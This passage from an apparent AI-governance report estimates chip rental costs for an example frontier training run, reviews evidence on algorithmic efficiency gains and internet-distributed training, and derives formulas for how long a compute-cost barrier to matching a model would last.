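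Later figures are higher but vary. *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (정, 2026) reports that the trading platform Ornn put the H100's rental price at $3.28 an hour on 7 September, up 22 percent in a month. In mid-October, an index of transactions stood at $2.74 while the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). Eastmoney's *直击英伟达财报电话会 Token降价、旧芯片涨租* (2026) reports that in November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, told investors that customers were renewing long leases on chips of the H100's generation at up to twice the original price. It adds that Nvidia was by then shipping Vera Rubin, the generation after Blackwell, in volume.

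There are some signs that the shortage of computing power is easing. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden surplus of servers. New American restrictions on computing for Chinese users may have freed some capacity, perhaps a gigawatt by one cloud executive's estimate. But *Бульбашка ШІ тримається упевнено* (Сизов, 2026) quotes index providers who saw only a small, one-time dip in short-term rentals. In early December, a B200, a Blackwell chip, rented for $8.92 an hour on Ornn's figures and $6.62 on SemiAnalysis's, both well above their levels three months earlier.

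### Pricing the example run

At 40 percent utilisation, the example run takes about 70 million hours of H100 time. Renting that time costs about $120 million at the October 2025 rate and $165 million at the March 2026 rate. A B200 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100 in 16-bit arithmetic, so the same run takes about 31 million hours of B200 time.

| Date | Chip and type of price | Price per hour | Cost of the example run |
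|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2023 | H100, one-year contract | $3.05 | $214 million |
| October 2025 | H100, one-year contract | $1.70 | $120 million |
| March 2026 | H100, one-year contract | $2.35 | $165 million |
| September 2026 | H100, Ornn | $3.28 | $230 million |
| October 2026 | H100, transactions | $2.74 | $192 million |
| October 2026 | H100, median advertised | $3.53 | $248 million |
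| December 2026 | B200, SemiAnalysis | $6.62 | $204 million |
| December 2026 | B200, Ornn | $8.92 | $275 million |

The later rows overstate the increase because they include short-term rentals, which usually cost more than one-year contracts. Even so, a developer renting chips in late 2026 would have paid about as much for the example run as one who signed a contract in early 2023, although chips had improved greatly by then.

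A developer gets the one-year rates only by renting for the whole year. Renting 32,000 H100s for a year costs about $480 million at the October 2025 rate or $660 million at the March 2026 rate. Providers typically want a quarter of that in advance, which is as much as the run itself costs. The developer can use the other nine months if it has experiments to do or customers to serve, but it must be able to finance them.

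Buying the chips would cost about $830 million at the 2025 price, before servers, networking and power. If they lasted four years, the 90-day run would use up about $50 million of their value. The remainder of the rental price covers the rest of the data centre, its electricity, and the owner's profit, which grows when chips are scarce.

### How chips can improve while their use gets more expensive

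Price-performance depends on what a manufacturer charges for a chip, while rent depends on what users will pay for an hour on it. When chips are scarce, users bid up the rent regardless of what the chips cost to make. In early September, according to 정, a B200 cost about 2.1 times as much to rent as an H100 and was about 2.3 times as fast, so renters paid nearly the same per operation on either. Most of the benefit of the better chip went to its owner. Owners of older chips could raise their rents too, since customers who couldn't get a B200 would take an H100.

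Demand for AI computing power may well keep growing faster than supply for a while. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) summarises an informal estimate that demand for tokens (the pieces of words that language models read and write) was growing about tenfold a year, while the number that the world's chips could serve was growing three- to fourfold.

Meanwhile, the price users pay for tokens has fallen. Phillips (2026), in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, attributes this to cheaper open-weight models and a price war between OpenAI and Anthropic. Cheaper tokens do not make a training run cheaper, because the developer pays for hours on chips. But they could eventually help bring chip rents down, because businesses' spending on AI pays for the chips, and Phillips reports that this spending has slowed sharply even as businesses' use of AI has surged.

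The 38 percent increase in one-year rents delays the fall of the cost barrier by about a year. It offsets roughly ten months of hardware progress at 49 percent a year, or twelve months at 37 percent. Doubling rents would offset about two years. The barrier would stay in place only if rents for a given chip kept rising about as fast as price-performance improves, by 40 percent or more every year.

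That seems unlikely, because high rents attract investment. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year. The largest cloud companies were on course to spend $770 billion on capital projects in 2026 and over $1 trillion in 2027. But new supply is slow to arrive, since a gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build. The previous shortage, in 2023 and 2024, was followed by steadily falling rents until October 2025. A second shortage of similar length would be consistent with a delay of a couple of years, which might still be valuable to a government that wanted time to prepare.

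The shortage protects the leading developers more than the hourly price suggests. They sign four- or five-year contracts for clusters of 24,000 to 48,000 of Nvidia's newest chips, often before the clusters are built, and they renew their leases on old chips instead of letting them return to the market. A newcomer with $165 million in March 2026 would have struggled to find 32,000 H100s at any price. The shortage could end much faster than it developed if a few large customers cut back.

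### What the rental bill leaves out

The $120 million or $165 million covers only one successful run. Before that run, the team has to test designs and settings on smaller models, and such experiments took most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024. If the final run used a quarter of a project's compute, the total chip cost would be four times as high, or $480 million to $660 million.

*The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier et al., 2024) estimated that the chips and the research staff for models such as GPT-4 both cost tens of millions of dollars. Developers also pay to license, collect and clean data, and to run the later stages of training, which depend on human judgements or specially built practice tasks.

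*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while Meta was training its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s. That is about one every three hours, and most were caused by faulty hardware. Each time, the engineers had to restart from the last saved copy of the model. They still kept the system doing useful work more than 90 percent of the time, but that took software and experience that a new team may lack. With 32,000 chips, failures would come about twice as often. A run can also fail because the model stops improving or turns out badly, and then the developer has to pay for some or all of it again.

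### Why ordinary training needs fast links

The simplest way to divide a training run is to give each group of chips a full copy of the model and different examples to work on. Each group calculates how its copy's parameters should change. The groups then average their changes, which keeps the copies identical, before taking the next step. A run has many thousands of these steps.

For a model of 10 billion parameters, at two bytes each, the averaging requires every group to send at least 20 gigabytes at each step. This takes 0.4 seconds over a 400-gigabit-per-second link, of the kind that connects chips in a modern data centre. Over a 100-megabit-per-second internet connection it takes 27 minutes, and the chips would be idle for almost all of that time.

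Large models need even faster links inside each group. Training commonly takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, because the chips must store the parameters, the proposed changes and some running averages. A model of 72 billion parameters therefore needs over a terabyte, more than 14 H100s can hold. Chips that share one copy of a model exchange intermediate results many times during each training step, so they normally sit in the same rack or building.

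Researchers have made much more progress with the links between groups. In *DiLoCo* (Douillard et al., 2023), each group trains alone for about 500 steps. The groups then average the changes in their parameters, use the average to update a shared model, and start again from that model. With eight groups, the method matched ordinary training while communicating 500 times less, on models of up to 400 million parameters. Google researchers later tested it on models of several billion parameters and found that it continues to perform well as models grow.

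While the groups work separately, their copies of the model diverge, and averaging copies that have diverged too far wastes some of the work. Adding more groups makes this worse. Each group must still be able to hold the whole model, so people with only one or two chips can't help train a large one.

### The largest training runs over the internet

In 2024, the company Prime Intellect used a version of DiLoCo to train INTELLECT-1, a model of 10 billion parameters, on a trillion tokens. Thirty providers contributed chips, and at most 14 machines, each with eight H100s, worked at once on three continents. The project cut communication about 400-fold by sending the differences in a compressed 8-bit form. The chips spent 83 percent of the time computing when spread across the continents, and 96 percent when all were in the United States. By a standard rule of thumb of six operations per parameter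 per token, training INTELLECT-1 took 6 × 10^22 FLOP. That is about 1/1,700 of the example run and 1/8,000 of Grok 4's training.

Prime Intellect made INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-parameter model from 2025, by taking a finished model from the Chinese company Alibaba and improving its reasoning with reinforcement learning. In this method, a model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. It suits scattered chips because most of the work is generating attempts, which a machine can do alone for some time before it needs an updated copy of the model. Alibaba had already done most of the computing, about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP by the same rule. Even including that, the total is less than a hundredth of Grok 4's.

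The largest run that started from scratch is Covenant-72B, from 2026, with 72 billion parameters and about 1.1 trillion tokens. Anyone with suitable hardware could join or leave during training. Participants sent only the few percent of changes that mattered most, heavily compressed. The run took about 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, which is eight times as much as INTELLECT-1 but 1/200 of the example run and 1/1,000 of Grok 4's. About 150 H100s in one room could have done the same computing in 90 days, for less than $1 million at the March 2026 rate. Covenant-72B is good evidence that the method works with a large model and a changing set of participants, but it doesn't show that volunteers can assemble an amount of computing power that would otherwise be out of reach.

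Large developers can use related methods to train a model across several of their own sites. In 2023, Google trained Gemini Ultra across several data centres connected by private links far faster than an ordinary internet connection. As these techniques improve, they could weaken rules that depend on the size of a single cluster.

Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) found that the largest internet runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier training, but were still about 1,000 times smaller. Epoch AI judged considerably larger runs technically feasible but thought such projects unlikely to catch up with the leading companies. If both growth rates continued, the gap would shrink fourfold a year and close in about five years. But the internet runs started from almost nothing, which makes fast growth easier at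 first, and frontier runs would by then be some 3,000 times larger than Grok 4's. Matching them would take the equivalent of 500 million H100s for 90 days, about a tenth of the world's stock of AI chips even if that stock kept tripling every year. The project would have to find the money to rent those chips or persuade their owners to turn away paying customers.

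## Estimating how fast better algorithms and data cut the compute needed

Better chips lower the price of each of the 10^26 operations in the example run, while better algorithms and data reduce the number of operations needed. Researchers agree that this number has been falling, but their estimates of the decline range from less than twofold to about 60-fold a year. After three years, the example run would need an eighth of the compute if the amount needed halves every year, or a thousandth if it falls tenfold every year.

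### What a compute efficiency gain is

The compute efficiency gain is the factor by which better methods reduce the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability. If the old methods take 10^26 FLOP and the new ones take 2.5 × 10^25, the gain is four. On a graph with training compute on the horizontal axis, in powers of ten, and capability on the vertical axis, each set of methods gives an upward-sloping line, because more compute produces more capability. Better methods move the line to the left, and the size of that move is the compute efficiency gain.

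A developer can also use the gain to build a better model. Training with 10^26 FLOP and the new methods gives the result that would have taken 4 × 10^26 FLOP with the old ones. Researchers call the larger figure the run's effective compute. Anson Ho of Epoch AI, who explains the idea in *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), prefers "software progress" to the usual "algorithmic progress" because better training data produces part of the gain.

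To predict when a capability will spread, a regulator needs to know how quickly the compute required to match it falls. Researchers can observe this catch-up speed by comparing later models with the first one to reach the same level. The speed at which better methods advance the frontier is harder to measure because it depends on how well last year's methods would have performed with this year's largest compute budgets, and nobody runs that comparison at full scale. Catch-up is often faster than frontier progress because followers know the goal is reachable, often know roughly how the leader reached it, and can train on the leader's outputs (distillation).

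### Fitting lines and fitting equations

One way to measure catch-up is to pick a level of capability, find each model that reached it with less compute than any earlier model, and plot that compute against the release date. The slope of a line through the points shows how much the compute needed falls each year. If the least compute used to reach that level was 10^25 FLOP one January and 10^24 FLOP the next, the compute needed fell tenfold in a year.

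This method needs few assumptions, but each line usually has only a handful of points, so one unusual model can change its slope enormously. Ho gives the example of GPT-5, which came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well, and used roughly a fifth of the training compute. If the compute needed fell fivefold every month, it would fall about 240-million-fold in a year.

The alternative is to fit an equation to many models at once. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, use a simple one:

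capability = k × log(compute) + b

Here *k* measures how much capability increases with extra compute, and *b* measures the quality of the methods. If *b* rises by Δb in a year, the compute needed for a fixed capability falls by a factor of exp(Δb ÷ k). The result depends heavily on *k*. If *k* is small, extra compute adds little capability, so better methods must explain most of the observed improvement, and the estimated yearly reduction in compute is large.

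### Estimates from 2012 to 2026

The earliest estimates concern image recognition. Hernandez and Brown (2020) found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, the leading image classifier of 2012, fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, or 1.7-fold a year. This is the figure Narayanan and Kapoor cited. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) fitted a statistical model to ImageNet results and found that the compute needed halved every nine months, or fell 2.5-fold a year. Their 95 percent interval for the halving time, four to 25 months, corresponds to a fall of between eightfold and 1.4-fold a year.

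The most often quoted estimate for language models is that the compute needed falls by a factor of three each year. It comes from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), which fitted a statistical model to data on how well 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 predicted text. The estimate covers only pretraining. With updated data, the 95 percent interval for the yearly factor runs from 1.5 to 64.

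In *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), an analysis from the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Aaron Scher found much faster catch-up in more recent models. He took Epoch AI's estimates of training compute and scores on an index that averages ten benchmarks (standard tests of AI models). Using models from 2023 to 2025, he fitted a line at each of a dozen capability levels to estimate how fast the compute needed to reach that level fell. The median decline was 16-fold a year. An average weighted toward the levels where he trusted the data more gave a decline of about 60-fold a year.

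The lines vary widely, from a twofold yearly fall at one level to 30,000-fold at another. Critics suspected that two expensive and inefficient models, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, had inflated the results. When Scher removed both, the average dropped to 44-fold but the median stayed at 16-fold, so the median is the safer figure. He also compared two Alibaba models released seven and a half months apart. The newer one scored higher with about a tenth of the training compute, a rate of roughly 40-fold a year. However, it reasons at length before it answers, so extra inference compute offsets part of the training saving. Scher forecast a 20-fold fall for the following year, with an 80 percent interval of twofold to 200-fold.

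Ho, Denain and colleagues combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single scale of capability. They estimated *k* from three generations of Meta's Llama models, because models within a generation share methods and differ mainly in compute. With an average *k* of 0.168 and a yearly rise in *b* of 0.297, the compute needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold a year. The estimate is about ninefold when based on the models with the best methods at each date instead of the most capable ones.

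| Estimate | Models studied | Method | Yearly fall in compute needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | Image classifiers, 2012–2019 | Cheapest model at a fixed level | 1.7-fold |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | ImageNet classifiers | Statistical model | 2.5-fold (1.4 to 8) |
| *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* | Language models, 2012–2023 | Statistical model | 3-fold (1.5 to 64) |
| Scher at MIRI | Language models, 2023–2025 | Cheapest model at each of several levels | 16- to 60-fold |
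| Ho, Denain and colleagues | Language models up to 2025 | Statistical model | 6-fold (1 to 50) |
| Ho, February 2026 | Review of earlier estimates | Judgement | 10-fold (80 percent interval: 2 to 50) |

Ho intends his tenfold guess to cover all training, including the stages after pretraining. He calls the evidence "pretty shoddy" and says his guess might change from one day to the next.

### Why the estimates disagree

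Leading companies rarely disclose how much compute they use, so every estimate relies on a small or uncertain set of models. Ho, Denain and colleagues had only four models in each Llama generation. They estimated that the compute needed fell fivefold a year based on the first generation, fourfold based on the second and 20-fold based on Llama 3.1, and could not explain the difference.

Developers also tune models to do well on popular benchmarks. A small new model may then match a large old one on the test without matching it at other work, which makes progress look faster than it is. Ho thinks this effect is modest because the improvements partly carry over to other tasks.

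Most estimates largely miss improvements made after pretraining. Developers now use reinforcement learning to improve models greatly, but they publish little about how much compute it takes. Ho and Berg (2025) estimated that early reasoning models got about a tenfold gain on some science and mathematics benchmarks. A period that includes this gain will show faster progress than one that doesn't, and nobody knows how often gains of that size will come.

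Parker Whitfill raised a more basic problem with statistical models that assume all developers have equally good methods at any given date. If the richest developers also have the best methods, such a model attributes some of the gains from those methods to compute, and so underestimates progress. It overestimates progress if developers with poor methods compensate by using more compute. According to Ho, Whitfill's correction could give an estimated rate of progress up to nine times slower than the one in one of Ho's papers.

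In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) studied 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They estimated that some developers needed up to 61 times as much compute as others to reach the same score. Even within one company, efficiency varied about 40-fold between the 10th and 90th percentiles of its models. Efficiency gains shared by all developers came to 7.5-fold between early 2023 and late 2024, or about 3.5-fold a year. But estimated efficiency was almost the same in the middle and last parts of the period, so nearly all of the shared gain came early.

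In the same data, the compute needed to catch up to a low fixed score, measured by the smallest model that reached it, fell 50-fold among major developers and about 8,000-fold with small developers included. At the frontier, however, Mertens and colleagues attribute 80 to 90 percent of performance to compute. That share is uncertain because it relies on outside guesses of compute that developers haven't disclosed. The guess for GPT-4.5, about 4 × 10^27 FLOP, is eight times Epoch AI's figure for the largest known run. The pattern was similar, though, when models with such guesses were left out.

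The rate also depends on the skill. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) used thousands of models from 2022 to 2026 to estimate the best scores that developers could reach with a given amount of pretraining compute. On four of six benchmarks, limits fitted to older models still described newer ones well. In mathematical reasoning, the best attainable score for a given amount of compute kept rising. A single average rate could therefore be far too high for one dangerous skill and too low for another.

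### Experiments on gains that grow with scale

Past models can't show which inventions produced the gains, because developers changed many things at once. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested some of the inventions directly by training small language models, with 1.6 million to 29 million parameters, on the same collection of web text.

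Most language models today are Transformers, a design from 2017 that relates all the words in a passage to one another at the same time. The researchers replaced parts of a small modern Transformer with older versions. These parts included the functions that transform signals inside the network, the way it records word order, and the optimiser, which decides how to adjust the parameters at each step. For each swap, they measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same error. Most of the newer parts saved less than half the compute. The savings also overlapped. A modern Transformer would be 21.7 times as efficient as the older design it replaced if the separate gains multiplied together, but the measured figure was 7.9.

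That older design was the LSTM (long short-term memory network), which reads text one word at a time and keeps a running summary. Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and Transformers at a range of sizes and compared how quickly their errors fell. In the first version of the paper, the Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16 FLOP. In a later revision, the gain was 7.9-fold for a fairly high level of error and 29-fold for a lower one.

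The gain grows because the Transformer's line on the graph is steeper. For each design, the error that further training could still remove follows a power law:

removable error = A × compute^(−a)

The revised estimate of *a* is 0.093 for the modern Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. At equal error, the Transformer's gain over the LSTM therefore grows in proportion to the LSTM's compute raised to the power 1 − 0.067/0.093, or 0.28. Each tenfold increase in the LSTM's compute nearly doubles the gain. A Transformer with 2017-style parts had an *a* of 0.089, close to the modern value, so later changes to its parts did little to increase *a*.

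A second change, in how developers divide compute between model size and data, also matters more in larger runs. In 2020, OpenAI researchers recommended spending most additional compute on making models larger. DeepMind's 2022 "Chinchilla" study found that parameters and data should grow in equal proportion. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that this correction reduced the compute needed by a factor of 3.7 at 2023 compute levels.

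They then extended the measured curves to the scale of real models. In the first version, according to Ho, the total gain at 10^23 FLOP was over 20,000-fold, close to the 22,000-fold that *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* had estimated for 2012 to 2023. The revision extends the curves only to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, typical of notable models in 2023, and estimates a total gain of 3,360-fold, or about 2.1-fold a year. That total multiplies 352-fold from the move from the LSTM to the Transformer, 3.7-fold from the Chinchilla correction, and 2.6-fold from everything else.

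These totals are uncertain because the experiments stopped at about 10^18 FLOP, and below 10^17 for LSTMs, which leaves at least four powers of ten to extrapolate. If the difference between the two exponents changes by a quarter while the result at 10^16 FLOP stays fixed, the total can range from 485-fold to about 36,000-fold. Engineers also have far less experience scaling LSTMs than Transformers, so better LSTM settings might have narrowed the difference. The evidence that the gain grows within the tested range is much stronger than the evidence for its size at 10^22 or 10^23 FLOP.

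### Why richer developers may gain more

If the most important inventions work best in large runs, a developer with a small budget benefits less from them. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that at 10^16 FLOP, a decade of algorithmic progress may have improved efficiency only about 20-fold, less than the 32-fold gain they credit to hardware. Developers near the frontier gained a factor of thousands or more from the same published ideas.

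Later inventions may follow the same pattern. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* discusses mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each word. Gundlach and colleagues counted this design as a constant twofold gain, but one of the papers that Forethought cites estimates a sevenfold gain at 10^22 FLOP and another a 20-fold gain at 10^20. Each found that the gain grows with compute. Reinforcement learning probably works better in large models too, because training can strengthen what worked only if the model solves the problem some of the time, but no one has yet measured that effect cleanly.

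Rich developers may also be the first to find such inventions. A method that looks ordinary in a small test may be far better in a large one, and only a few companies can afford large tests. But once they publish the method or competitors work it out, anyone with the money for a large run gets the full benefit.

Efficiency gains that depend on scale can also distort forecasts of how quickly others can catch up. Suppose developers had switched from LSTMs to Transformers in 2018 and then invented nothing more, while their budgets kept growing. Their efficiency would seem to improve every year when measured against the LSTM. But someone trying to match one of their existing models would need as much compute as before, because that model already uses a Transformer. Gundlach and colleagues show that the same series of modern models can appear to improve by 63 percent a year when compared with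 the LSTM, but not at all when compared with a recent Transformer.

Past rates may therefore exaggerate how quickly a limit on the size of training runs would become obsolete. Forethought calculates that from 2017 to 2025, efficiency doubled about every seven months as runs grew, but would have doubled only every 13 months with runs fixed at 10^18 FLOP. Even the slower rate comes almost entirely from the one-time switch to the Transformer. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme case in which new algorithms help only while compute keeps growing, and capability eventually stops rising once compute stops growing.

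But the move to the Transformer cannot explain why Scher found that the compute needed for a fixed score fell between 2023 and 2025, because the language models he compared were already Transformers.

### Better data as the main cause

Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, argued that much of what is counted as algorithmic progress comes from better data. Early models learned from largely unfiltered web pages. Developers now filter those pages heavily, pay experts to write examples, and use existing models to generate text suited to the skills they want. They spend billions of dollars on such data, which suggests that it improves their models.

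Gundlach and colleagues trained all their models on the same dataset, so they could not detect gains from better data. They took a rough estimate of those gains, at most threefold, from other papers and left it out of their main total.

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tested the idea by training models on every combination of seven published recipes and seven public datasets, one of each for every year from 2019 to 2025. The recipes ranged from GPT-2's to that of OLMo 2, an open model, and the datasets ranged from pages popular on Reddit to carefully filtered scrapes of the web. They scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At 10^19 FLOP, better data cut the compute needed 12-fold, and better recipes cut it 3.7-fold. Together they cut it only about 15-fold over six years, or 1.57-fold a year, so the two kinds of gain overlapped much as the Transformer's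 parts did.

A comparison of complete projects gives a similar rate. Nanochat, a small open model, matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests for $73 of computing, about 600 times less than GPT-2 cost in 2019. Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, suggests dividing this reduction into sixfold from cheaper hardware, eightfold from better data, fivefold from better learning algorithms and 2.5-fold from more efficient software. Excluding hardware, the reduction is 100-fold in seven years, or 1.9-fold a year. The division is a rough guess, but the total cost is easier to check.

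Neither comparison shows how much improved data helps in a run ten million times larger than Patel and Han's. They expect filtering to matter less at that scale, because a large model has the capacity to learn from mediocre text as well as good text, and strict filtering leaves too little to train on. Developers also cannot keep improving their data indefinitely by filtering the same web. But the experiment may understate the gains from better data, because it left out expert-written and AI-generated data, which may have grown more important since, and because easy multiple-choice questions may not reveal gains in programming or mathematics.

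Better data and scale-dependent algorithms probably both contributed. Ho doubts that either can account for a tenfold yearly gain over a long period. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart. At tenfold a year, the later methods would be about a million times as efficient, which seems too much for two fairly similar designs, even with much better data.

### Choosing a range for a policy calculation

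Official and academic documents use very different ranges for how much the compute needed falls each year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives two- to sixfold, while *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, uses three- to 60-fold. An analyst can choose a range for a particular rule as follows.

1. Decide whether the question is about catch-up or the frontier. To estimate when others could match an existing model, use rates for a fixed capability. Rates for the frontier are relevant to how far the leaders will have moved by then.
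2. Look for evidence about a similar skill at a similar scale. Results at 10^19 FLOP are useful as a cautious lower estimate, but they are weak evidence about a run of 10^26.
3. Count compute in the same way as the rule. If the rule counts only a model's own training run, then a model that learns from a larger one's outputs will look extremely efficient, because the larger model's compute is missing from the total.
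4. Keep hardware gains out of the rate. If engineers restore a chip's utilisation from 40 to 60 percent after a cluster grows, Byrnes points out, a company may call this a 1.5-fold algorithmic gain. It reduces the cost of the run, but not the number of operations. Falling prices for using finished models are a separate matter too. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that algorithms make inference about three times as efficient each year, which happens to equal the older figure for training.
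5. Calculate with a low, a middle and a high rate, and show all the results.

For catch-up with a general-purpose model, Ho's rates of twofold, tenfold and 50-fold are a reasonable starting point. Twofold is close to both the nanochat comparison and the extrapolation by Gundlach and colleagues. The table shows how much compute would match the example run at each rate. It also includes threefold because the tenfold rate may not last, since it reflects a few recent years in which reasoning models and AI-generated data arrived together.

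| Yearly fall | Halving time | FLOP needed after one year | FLOP needed after three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 12 months | 5 × 10^25 | 1.3 × 10^25 |
| 3-fold | 7.6 months | 3.3 × 10^25 | 3.7 × 10^24 |
| 10-fold | 3.6 months | 10^25 | 10^23 |
| 50-fold | 2.1 months | 2 × 10^24 | 8 × 10^20 |

The highest rate is suitable only for a short period. If it continued for three years, a developer could match the example run with about 1/75 of the compute used to train INTELLECT-1 over the internet in 2024. The rate is much easier to believe for a single year, particularly for a single skill developers had not worked on before.

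Future rates could also exceed past ones if AI systems take over more of the research. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, modelled whether AI progress could keep accelerating without more chips or human researchers, and found that it did in 49 percent of simulations. The model leaves out possible shortages of compute for training and experiments, which Ho thinks would slow the acceleration. The largest source of uncertainty in the result is the rate of efficiency progress, for which existing estimates differ by a factor of about ten.

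An analyst can reduce that uncertainty by making forecasts and checking them against later models. Scher named a model, its estimated training compute and its score, and predicted the minimum compute needed to match that score a year later. A regulator could do the same for each capability that worries it, and replace the middle rate if models that need less compute match the capability much earlier or later than predicted.

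## Calculating how long a compute barrier lasts

Cheaper chips and better methods both lower the cost of matching the example run, and their gains multiply. If hardware improves 1.49-fold a year and algorithms threefold, the cost falls about 4.5-fold a year. At that rate, matching a run that cost $165 million in March 2026 would cost $1 million by the second half of 2029. But the leading developers benefit from the same gains and will have more capable models by then. Whether the lower cost matters depends on whether the danger comes from a fixed level of capability or from having the most capable model.

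### How one improvement has two effects

Pilz and colleagues describe training as two conversions. Money buys operations, and operations buy performance:

operations = H(investment)

performance = A(operations) = A(H(investment))

H stands for hardware price-performance and A for the efficiency of algorithms. Performance is something a developer can measure directly, such as the loss on a test set. A capability is a task the model can do in the real world, such as writing working software. In the framework, a capability appears once performance passes some level.

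Both conversions improve each year. Suppose that next year a dollar buys 1.49 times as many operations and each operation achieves as much as three do now. A company will then be able to train a model for $1 million that costs $4.47 million today, which is the access effect. A company that keeps spending $4.47 million will get a better model, which is the performance effect. On a graph of performance against investment, the access effect is the curve's horizontal shift at a fixed performance, and the performance effect is its vertical shift at a fixed budget.

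Pilz and colleagues illustrate this with three actors: a company that spends heavily to push the frontier, a smaller company with a moderate budget, and an individual or small research group. At the start, none of them can train a model with some capability X. As efficiency improves, the large investor reaches X first, then the smaller company, and eventually the individual. In the version GovAI published, the large investor has already reached a more dangerous capability, Y, by the time the smaller company reaches X.

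The example assumes that budgets stay constant, that everyone gets the same efficiency gains, and that nobody can use a model they did not train. Pilz and colleagues relax all three assumptions later in the paper. The third is the least realistic, because others can run a model once its parameters have been published or stolen.

### The duration formula

If hardware improves by a factor *h* each year and algorithms by a factor *a*, the cost of reaching a fixed capability after *t* years is:

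cost after *t* years = cost today ÷ (h × a)^t

Setting that cost equal to an actor's budget and solving for *t* gives the wait:

years = ln(cost today ÷ budget) ÷ ln(h × a)

The example run costs $165 million today. With a budget of $1 million, the numerator is ln(165), or 5.11. If hardware improves 1.49-fold a year and algorithms threefold, the denominator is ln(1.49 × 3), or 1.50. Dividing the two gives a wait of 3.4 years.

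A similar formula gives the time until a capability that now takes 10^26 FLOP will take less than 10^25, the training compute at which the EU's rules presume systemic risk. That time is ln(10) ÷ ln(a). Hardware prices don't affect it, because the threshold is measured in operations, not dollars.

| Yearly algorithmic gain | Years until the run costs $1 million, hardware improving 1.49-fold | Same, with flat hardware prices | Years until it takes under 10^25 FLOP |
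|---|---|---|---|
| 2.23-fold | 4.3 | 6.4 | 2.9 |
| 3-fold | 3.4 | 4.6 | 2.1 |
| 10-fold | 1.9 | 2.2 | 1.0 |
| 60-fold | 1.1 | 1.2 | 0.6 |

The lowest rate is slightly above the 2.1-fold rate that Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated from their training experiments, at which the barrier would last 4.5 years. The highest is MIRI's weighted average. The tenfold rate is the median that Ho and colleagues found by comparing individual models directly. Their results ranged from twofold to 400-fold, and they consider the method quite unreliable.

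Newer evidence gives the threefold rate some support. Tadepalli reports that the price of running open-weight models at a fixed score on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, has fallen 3.22-fold a year after adjusting for hardware gains. The figure describes inference, but it is close to the older estimates for pretraining. Its 90 percent interval, 1.54- to 6.75-fold, corresponds to a wait of between 2.2 and 6.1 years. Even an analyst who is confident in the threefold rate should therefore plan for a range about four years wide.

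If hardware prices stay flat, the wait is two years longer when algorithms improve slowly, but only about a month longer at the 60-fold rate. At the threefold rate, training the model takes less than 10^25 FLOP after 2.1 years but still costs about $7 million. A rule that relied only on that threshold would stop covering such models more than a year before a company with $1 million could train one.

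At 4.47-fold a year, a tenfold smaller budget makes the barrier last only 1.5 years longer. If the large investor reaches capability X with the example run, a company with $10 million can match it after 1.9 years and a group with $100,000 after 4.9. One H100 can do about 1/32,000 of the example run in 90 days. After about seven years, hardware that costs the same could do the whole run in 90 days. *The Closing Window* gives a similar example, in which compute-based governance would probably become infeasible because a single consumer chip is enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model.

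The wait also depends on when a developer first reached the capability. The $165 million is the price of 10^26 FLOP at March 2026 rents. If a developer first reached the capability with 10^26 FLOP a year earlier, better methods would already have cut the requirement to a third by March 2026, and the remaining wait would be 2.7 years instead of 3.4.

### A check against GPT-2

The cost of reproducing OpenAI's GPT-2 shows the combined effect of better hardware and algorithms over a longer period. The developer of nanochat, quoted in Willison (2026), calculates that this cost fell 600-fold over seven years, or about 2.5-fold a year. At that rate, the cost of the example run would take 5.6 years to fall to $1 million, longer than any of the table's estimates that assume improving hardware.

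*Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* compares the original GPT-2 with a 2024 replication. Over those five years, the price of an operation fell about tenfold, while the number of operations needed fell about threefold. Algorithms contributed less than hardware, as the experiments by Gundlach and colleagues would suggest for such a small model. This slow algorithmic progress is a reason to doubt the estimates of fast progress for small runs, but it is weak evidence about a run at least ten thousand times larger.

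### Testing the assumptions

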